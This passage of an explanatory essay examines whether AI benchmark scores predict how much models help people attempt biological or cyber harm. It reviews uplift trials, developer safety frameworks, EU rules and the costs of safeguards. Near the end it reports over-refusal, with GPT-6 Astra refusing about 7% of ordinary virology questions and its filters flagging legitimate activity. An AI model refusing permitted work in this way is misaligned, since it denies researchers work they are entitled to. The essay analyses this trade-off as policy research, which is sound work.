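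People often described the problem incompletely, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of conversations. Even when a model did mention one, many people left it out of their answer, perhaps because the model had listed several conditions and they couldn't tell which to believe. Better models might get fuller descriptions by asking more questions, but it may be harder to help people choose among the conditions listed, because someone who needs the advice is in a poor position to judge it.

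A score of 95% therefore went with no uplift, or even a loss. This is strong evidence against assuming that a high score means a large benefit, but not against benchmarks in general. All three models date from 2024, and the participants had little practice and nothing at stake, since the patients were fictional. An attacker with months to practice would learn to describe a problem. Like the medical test, though, the Virology Capabilities Test gives models problems that experts have already described.

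### A trial after the benchmark saturated

Researchers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also ran an uplift trial in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Their benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a published study's results from its code and data. Once agents became good enough to attempt every task, the researchers found from transcripts that 15 tasks contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. They corrected these tasks and added new ones, but the best agents still scored between 97% and 100%.

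Five of the researchers then tried to reproduce results from 20 other papers. They made 50 attempts, half by themselves and half with an agent running GPT-5.4, which had scored 97.4% on the corrected benchmark. Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long as attempts with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit, while none of the attempts with the agent did.

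In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, a person only started the agent, which then did all the work. Those sessions consisted mostly of the agent's working time, so human effort may have fallen by much more than half. This may also explain why the benchmark was a better guide here than in the medical trial. If the agent needs almost nothing from its user, there is little room for miscommunication between them. Benchmark scores may predict uplift better as agents take over whole tasks, at least for work on a computer. RAND's re-test of its hacking challenges, in which an agent needed only simple prompts, is another example.

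The trial did not check whether the reproduced results were correct, so it has no accuracy figure for users to compare with the agent's 97.4%. The participants were also authors of the paper and may have wanted the agent to do well. In addition, the benchmark score depends on both the model and the software it runs in. GPT-5.4 scored 95% in one piece of agent software and 51% in another at the same reasoning setting, so a prediction based on the higher score could be badly wrong for someone using the other software.

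### The paired results

The table puts these studies beside trials from earlier sections. The figures for ChatBench are averages over its five subjects.

| Study | Task | Model alone | People with AI | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Exam questions | GPT-4o 85%, Llama 61% | 75%, 67% | 55%, 58% |
| The Oxford-led trial | Naming a relevant condition | 95% | At most 34.5% | 47% |
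| Nadgir and colleagues | Reproducing published results | 97% (benchmark tasks) | 25 of 25 finished in time | 20 of 25 finished in time |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Virology Capabilities Test | 37.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested separately) | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | Not possible (o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
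| RAND's cyber trial and re-test | Harder hacking challenges | All solved (newer models) | Almost nobody succeeded | Almost nobody succeeded |

A correlation calculated from this table would be meaningless because the rows differ in task difficulty, participants' skill and what counts as success. In three of them, the model was also tested on different tasks from the people or was newer than the one they used. The virology test has the lowest score for a model alone and one of the largest gains for users, while the medical trial has a very high model score and a loss for users, but this doesn't show that weaker models help people more. Even a correlation between the "model alone" and "people with AI" columns would partly reflect how easy each task was for everyone.

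Small samples can mislead even when the measurements are comparable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared models' rankings on two safety benchmarks for agents. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but it was 0.02 across 18 models. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

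*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a programming study, comes closer to the proof described above. It randomly assigned 243 programmers to work without AI or with one of seven models, each offering either a chat window or automatic code suggestions. Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could. For both kinds of help, models with better benchmark scores made programmers more productive, mainly by saving time, but the gains in productivity were not proportional to the gains in score.

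This study is the best evidence that benchmarks can predict the direction of uplift. However, its tasks were short and resembled those in the benchmarks, and each condition had only about 30 people. The study also didn't use its results to predict the effect of a new model. How often programmers accepted a model's suggestions did not track how well they performed, so acceptance rates were a poor substitute for measuring their work.

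### Simulated users

If AI models could stand in for human participants, evaluators could repeat a trial on every new release. Chang and colleagues tried this by telling GPT-4o to act as a person with an exam question and talk to a chatbot. They then compared the simulated users' accuracy on each question with that of real users.

| Method of prediction | Correlation with people using GPT-4o | Correlation with people using Llama |
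|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's own accuracy | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated users, no extra training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated users trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without extra training, the simulation was a worse predictor of real people's performance than the chatbot's own score, and it cost more. It overestimated their performance because the simulated users made too few mistakes. Simulated patients in the Oxford-led trial also did better than real people, naming a relevant condition about 61% of the time, compared with at most 34.5%.

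Training the simulator on real conversations helped, but for Llama its predictions were only slightly better than the chatbot's own score. Chang and colleagues tested the trained simulator on new questions, but with the same two chatbots that had supplied the training conversations, so the test doesn't show whether it would work for a new model, which is what evaluators need it for. People may also change how they use AI as models improve, and a simulator trained on conversations from 2024 or 2025 would not reflect those changes.

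### Benchmarks that track general ability

A benchmark could also predict uplift without measuring anything specific to the danger, because more capable models do better at almost everything. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They gave 26 chat models a general ability score by combining their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, weighted to spread the models' scores as widely as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models on those benchmarks. They then compared how each safety benchmark ranked the models with how the general ability score ranked them.

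Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 for one on common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, had a weak negative correlation with general ability. Ren and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

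The link was even stronger for dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues counted ignorance as safe on WMDP, a set of weapons-related questions, so its correlations with general ability were negative, at −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity. Among those models, WMDP scores added little to general exam scores as a way to tell which model knew more dangerous biology.

This makes it harder to find out what causes uplift. If general ability and uplift both rise with each generation of models, dozens of benchmarks will correlate with uplift, including ones on history or grammar. More trials of ordinary models won't show which kinds of knowledge or ability cause it. A better test would compare two models with equal general ability, one of which knows much less about hazardous biology, like the models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance*. If novices gained less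 from that model, the knowledge that WMDP measures would contribute to uplift separately from general ability.

Later work supports part of Ren and colleagues' finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and also found that some safety benchmarks, including ones on ethics and bias, agreed more with tests of ability than with each other. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests did not fit this pattern. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked models quite differently, so a developer's choice of benchmark could decide which model looks safest.

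In one analysis, benchmarks marked by an AI judge resembled one another regardless of topic, while benchmarks on the same topic were not clearly more alike. This could affect predictions of uplift, because most tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple choice and most conversations with users are not.

Wang and colleagues add that a benchmark's correlation with general ability can depend on which measure evaluators report. One of their benchmarks asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Its correlation with MMLU scores was 0.71 when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they used accuracy on safe records alone. The correlation for safe records had been 0.85 across the first nine models they tested. A claim that a benchmark does or doesn't track general ability is therefore reliable only for a particular measure and a reasonably large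 set of models.

### Correlates of uplift

In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* (2026), Jasper Götting proposes that researchers study why participants succeed or fail, so that they learn more from each expensive trial. He wants them to find "correlates of uplift", named after the correlates of protection used in vaccine research. Correlates of protection are quick measurements, such as the level of certain antibodies in the blood, that researchers use to estimate whether a vaccine will prevent disease.

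In practice, the method would work like this:

1. Researchers run an uplift trial and keep detailed records of how people use the AI.
2. They look for the points at which the model's advice rescued participants or led them astray.
3. They write test questions about those points, or find existing ones.
4. They check that the questions reproduce what happened in the trial. If one model steered people around a common mistake and another didn't, the first should score higher.
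5. They put the questions to each new model and estimate how much more, or less, it would have helped.

SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and a large trial costs millions, though by METR's figures LAB-Bench cost more than the Active Site trial. Once a benchmark exists, testing another model on it costs far less than running another trial, and developers can run the benchmark before releasing the model.

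The essay reports no test of the idea. Rodriguez and colleagues did something close to the first half of such a test by reanalysing the Active Site trial to check whether newer models repeat the older models' mistakes. Nobody has yet shown that novices succeed more often with those newer models. Active Site's follow-up trial could test this, especially if someone used the old transcripts to predict the results and published the prediction before they came in.

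For the prediction to be right, several assumptions would have to hold:

- **The errors caused the failures.** Someone who received bad advice might have failed anyway, as many participants did in the cloning task even after choosing the right materials and method.
- **The same obstacles still matter.** Suppose that a project has three independent obstacles, each of which stops half of the people who reach it, so that 12.5% finish. A new model that removes one obstacle completely would raise its score on questions about that obstacle from 50% to 100%, but only 25% of people would finish.
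- **People would ask for the right help and follow it.** The medical trial shows that they may do neither. A question copied from an old transcript also tests only one moment in a conversation, and a better answer at that moment would have changed everything the person typed afterwards.
- **Developers haven't trained on the questions.** Transcripts contain few important errors, so the set would be small and easy to learn if it leaked.
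- **The trial resembled the threat.** Questions based on students' mistakes with harmless materials may say little about an experienced group working with a dangerous virus.

One reader of the essay pointed out that if a trial finds uplift, later models will presumably provide it too, and the remaining question is whether their safeguards work. So the method is most useful after a trial that found little or no uplift, when evaluators need to know how long they can rely on the result. If a new model avoids the errors that held participants back, evaluators should stop relying on the result, even though they can't say how large the uplift has become. If it still makes those errors, the result is somewhat more likely to hold, but the model could have become more helpful in ways the old transcripts don't cover.

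## How developers and regulators combine the two kinds of evidence

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how well its benchmark scores predict uplift. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a framework for these decisions. The frameworks list capabilities that would pose too great a risk without safeguards, and the companies test new models for signs of those capabilities.

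The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, describes three kinds of assessment, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe.
- Test whether the new model has a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as troubleshooting laboratory work.
- Simulate a large part of an attack, for example in an uplift trial with novices.

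A developer can stop at the first assessment that gives it good reason to think the model is safe. Benchmarks may be enough for a weak model, while a model that passes every test of expert skill may need a trial. The order isn't strict, because a developer can also run a trial to check whether its cheaper tests measure the right things.

### Which thresholds are about uplift

The table summarises the weapons and cyber thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

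| Developer and danger | The model reaches the threshold if it can… | Whose ability counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | People with the model |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | People with the model |
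| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "High" | give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | People with the model |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, "Critical" | help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a person | Either |
| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | remove limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Mainly the model |
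| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or attack such systems in new ways when given only a broad goal | The model |

Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its framework defined them in terms of uplift for both weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

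An agentic evaluation can test OpenAI's cyber thresholds fairly directly, because they mostly describe what a model does by itself. OpenAI's weapons thresholds mostly describe what people could do with a model's help, so only an uplift trial tests them directly, and a benchmark is an indirect substitute.

Some thresholds also specify a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed date prevents the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed because each release is compared only with the last. The usual control group, which has today's internet and no AI, roughly matches OpenAI's baseline but not Anthropic's example. To match that example, a trial would have to give the control group a model from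 2023. Otherwise, it would overstate the new model's danger relative to Anthropic's threshold.

### Tests that stand in for uplift

OpenAI hypothesizes that learning practical laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it gave GPT-6 Astra four stand-in tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, alongside outside testing and evidence from earlier laboratory studies. The model exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests. On the 156 questions about unpublished procedures, for example, it scored 48%, above the warning level of 36%.

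Three passes out of four is weaker evidence than it may seem, because one pass depends on counting refusals as correct answers and OpenAI thinks two of the three tests may be close to saturation. OpenAI treated the model as "High" as a precaution. It had done the same in 2025 with an earlier product, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that the company had no definitive evidence that that product's model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

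Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in advance in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. It now has to argue from whatever evidence it has. This lets Anthropic drop a saturated benchmark without rewriting its policy, but it also lets the company decide which evidence matters most after seeing the results. Outside review would help guard against this, but Anthropic says it is still working towards making such review routine. The policy guarantees a full review only in certain cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research.

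### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Anthropic commits to protecting models that reach either of its weapons thresholds with filters on dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security against model theft, among other measures. The protections must cover a wider range of uses at the threshold for new weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version of the policy, notes that Anthropic makes these commitments regardless of what its competitors do.

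Anthropic also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its model won't make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. It expects to meet this standard for known weapons but doesn't promise to meet it at every threshold if competitors don't. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops. This may be right, but every leading developer could use the same argument to justify going ahead.

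OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a "High" model. For a "Critical" model, it also requires them during development, and its 2025 framework says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI had to apply the "Critical" rule in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's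 most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

The model was released 27 days after the "cannot rule out" assessment. That was too short a time for an uplift trial like those in biology, but the decision didn't need one because the threshold concerns what the model can do on its own.

The case also shows how much depends on the company's judgement. OpenAI had not specified "Critical" safeguards in its 2025 framework, so it had to decide what would be adequate while preparing the model for release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company was revising the framework. Revision was probably necessary, and the new rules may be stricter, but rules give outsiders limited assurance if the company can rewrite them just as they start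 to constrain it.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act puts some of these duties into law. It requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. It asks them to:

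- assess risks that include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI;
- use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art and suit the risk;
- report to the EU's AI Office on why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

The code lists benchmarks and human uplift studies as examples of suitable methods, but it doesn't require an uplift study for every model. A company could therefore meet its duties without one if it could defend its other evidence.

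In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the EU code and a California law on frontier AI. This framework depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while the company's main framework depends on what a model can do. Computing power is easy to measure before testing begins, but it is a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model with specialised training might be more dangerous than a larger general one.

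CSIS recommends that US government agencies compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model. It also recommends that agencies buying frontier systems require new tests whenever a model's performance changes materially. The comparisons would produce the right kind of evidence for an uplift threshold, but they would be hard to carry out because no one can recruit a state as a trial participant, and even a trial of novices needs hundreds of people to detect a moderate effect.

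### Trials take months and releases take weeks

Luca Righetti's essay for METR describes a mismatch between how long human uplift studies take and how soon companies release models. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. Participants in Active Site's study spent eight weeks in the laboratory, during which companies launched four new frontier models, and the team had needed many more months to prepare.

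Companies have also found that testing too often can make tests less thorough. Anthropic used to repeat its full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. It extended the interval to six months in 2024 because frequent tests were taking up time that staff could have spent on better ones. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between.

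For uplift studies, money is a smaller obstacle than time. According to METR's figures, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, more than the Virology Capabilities Test benchmark ($0.4 million) but less than the LAB-Bench benchmark ($2.9 million).

A finished benchmark is much cheaper to run again than a trial. But Righetti notes that models beat most benchmarks within months, after which developers can no longer use them to rule out danger. Replacing a benchmark every six months would cost $0.8 million a year if each one cost $0.4 million, and $5.8 million if each were as expensive as LAB-Bench. Two trials at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million. Trial results also go out of date, so developers would have to pay for either method more than once.

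### Benchmarks for every release, trials twice a year

Righetti proposes that developers keep using benchmarks for each release and that researchers also run in-depth trials about twice a year. Each trial would cover several models and show whether the benchmarks are still a reasonable guide. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. The Frontier Model Forum likewise thinks trials may be more useful as periodic checks on the risk from AI in general than as a step before each release.

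Developers could combine the two methods by using uplift trials to interpret benchmark scores. If a trial found that novices gained little from a model with a high benchmark score, developers could stop treating that score as a sign of danger for similar models. If novices gained a lot, models with similar scores would probably need strong safeguards. The "correlates of uplift" that SecureBio hopes to find would make these comparisons more precise.

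However, developers would wait a long time for trial results on some models. Suppose a trial starts every six months and takes five months to produce results. If a model is released just after one trial starts, the next would start six months later and produce results five months after that, 11 months after the model's release. By then, its developer might have replaced it. Researchers could shorten the wait by adding new models during a trial, as Hong and colleagues did, or by running a continuous trial that keeps enrolling new participants. Righetti suggests a continuous trial for periods when developers need constant evidence.

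The proposal assumes that developers can reverse a release to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggested, the developer can tighten the filters or restrict access. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. Righetti accepts that the plan fails if the potential harm is too great, the next trial is too far away, or the developer can't undo the release.

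### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models don't meet this condition. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take back the copies or make users install better safeguards. If a trial finds a danger six months later, the developer can warn the public and use the finding in its next release, but it can't make the existing copies safer.

Developers of an open-weight model therefore need the evidence before release. Evaluators should also test the model after removing its safeguards and giving it further training, since attackers can do both. A developer that wanted to follow Righetti's plan could first offer the model only through its own service, run a trial, and publish the weights if the result was reassuring. This would delay publication by months, which the developer might not accept if competitors were publishing sooner.

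Trials of closed models could provide some of the evidence earlier. If open models trail closed ones in biology by the same 4 to 7 months that AISI found in hacking, a five-month trial that started when a closed model came out could finish anywhere from two months before an equally capable open model appeared to one month after. An open developer would learn little from the trial, though, if its model had different strengths from the one tested.

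Even a closed release is only partly reversible. A company can't undo harm or erase advice that an attacker has saved. If someone steals the model's weights, the company loses control of the model just as if it had published them.

### How far one trial should change a decision

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model doubles novices' odds of success, and an 80% chance that it makes no difference. The developer then runs a trial as large as Active Site's, which had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. If the model makes no difference, the trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

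The trial finds no significant effect. This could happen in two ways:

- The model doubles the odds, but the trial misses it: 0.20 × 0.64 = 0.128
- The model makes no difference, and the trial finds nothing: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.760

The chance that the model doubles the odds is now 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.760) = 14%, so the developer has learned only a little.

A trial of the same size has a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the developer's 20% estimate had been for a tripling, the first line would be 0.20 × 0.27 = 0.054, and the estimate would fall to 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.760) = 7%. The table also shows how a significant result would change each estimate.

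| Effect the developer worries about | Power | Estimate before | After no significant effect | After a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling of the odds | 36% | 20% | 14% | 64% |
| Tripling of the odds | 73% | 20% | 7% | 78% |
| Doubling of the odds, in a much larger trial | 90% | 20% | 3% | 82% |

The same null result can thus be fairly good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. The starting estimate matters too. A developer that initially put the probability of a doubling at 60% would still put it at 50% after the smaller trial.

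These calculations use only whether the result was significant, but the actual counts are more informative. In the Active Site trial, four of the nine people who completed all three core tasks had AI. With nine successes, that split would occur about 25% of the time if AI made no difference, and about 10.5% of the time if it doubled the odds. Using these figures lowers the estimated probability of a doubling from 20% to about 9%. The same method gives about 4% for a tripling.

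The developer should give the trial result less weight if its new model is better than the ones tested. If it knows only that the trial found no significant effect, and gives that finding a 50% chance of still applying, its estimated probability of a doubling would fall from 20% to about 17%. That is a good reason not to remove safeguards in late 2026 on the basis of a trial of mid-2025 models.

### Acting on benchmarks or waiting for trials

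The main argument for adding safeguards when a benchmark can no longer rule out danger is that a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. A biological attack might kill thousands of people, while an unnecessary filter is an inconvenience the company can later remove. Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti suspects that companies' filters for weapons-related requests took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for a worrying trial result before starting work would have to delay its next release or go ahead without the safeguards.

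The argument for waiting is that the safeguards create problems from the first day, while the danger may not exist. Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines or study disease. GPT-6 Astra refused about 7% of the questions in the virology test, which cover methods that ordinary researchers use. According to Axios, OpenAI has also warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity as cyber misuse. Constantin puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

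People who favour waiting can also cite the Active Site trial, in which models that outscored most virologists gave novices no significant advantage on the main outcome. If companies restrict every model that beats experts on a written test, they will restrict nearly every leading model from now on, whether or not it helps anyone cause harm.

Better safeguards would make the choice less stark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic can exempt trusted users from its filters. This helps established laboratories, but students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify. Righetti adds that companies that introduce safeguards early can use customers' complaints to reduce mistaken refusals.

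Some of the disagreement is about how bad each mistake would be, not about the evidence. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 10 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one, and that the safeguards would work. The safeguards are then worth having if the model has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous, or about 9%. A developer who estimates the chance at 14% should keep them, and one who estimates it at 7% should drop them. If missing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad, the cut-off is about 1%, and both should keep them. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, a ratio of 100 or more seems easier to defend than 10.

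For biological weapons, it therefore seems better to act on benchmarks first and relax the safeguards if trials are reassuring. But the restrictions are temporary only if some result could end them, so developers should say before a trial what that result would be and check that the trial is large enough to produce it. With a starting estimate of 20% and a cost ratio of 10, a null result would justify dropping the safeguards only if the trial had at least 62% power. If the trial had 36% power and was judged only by statistical significance, the safeguards would stay in place whether or not the result was significant.
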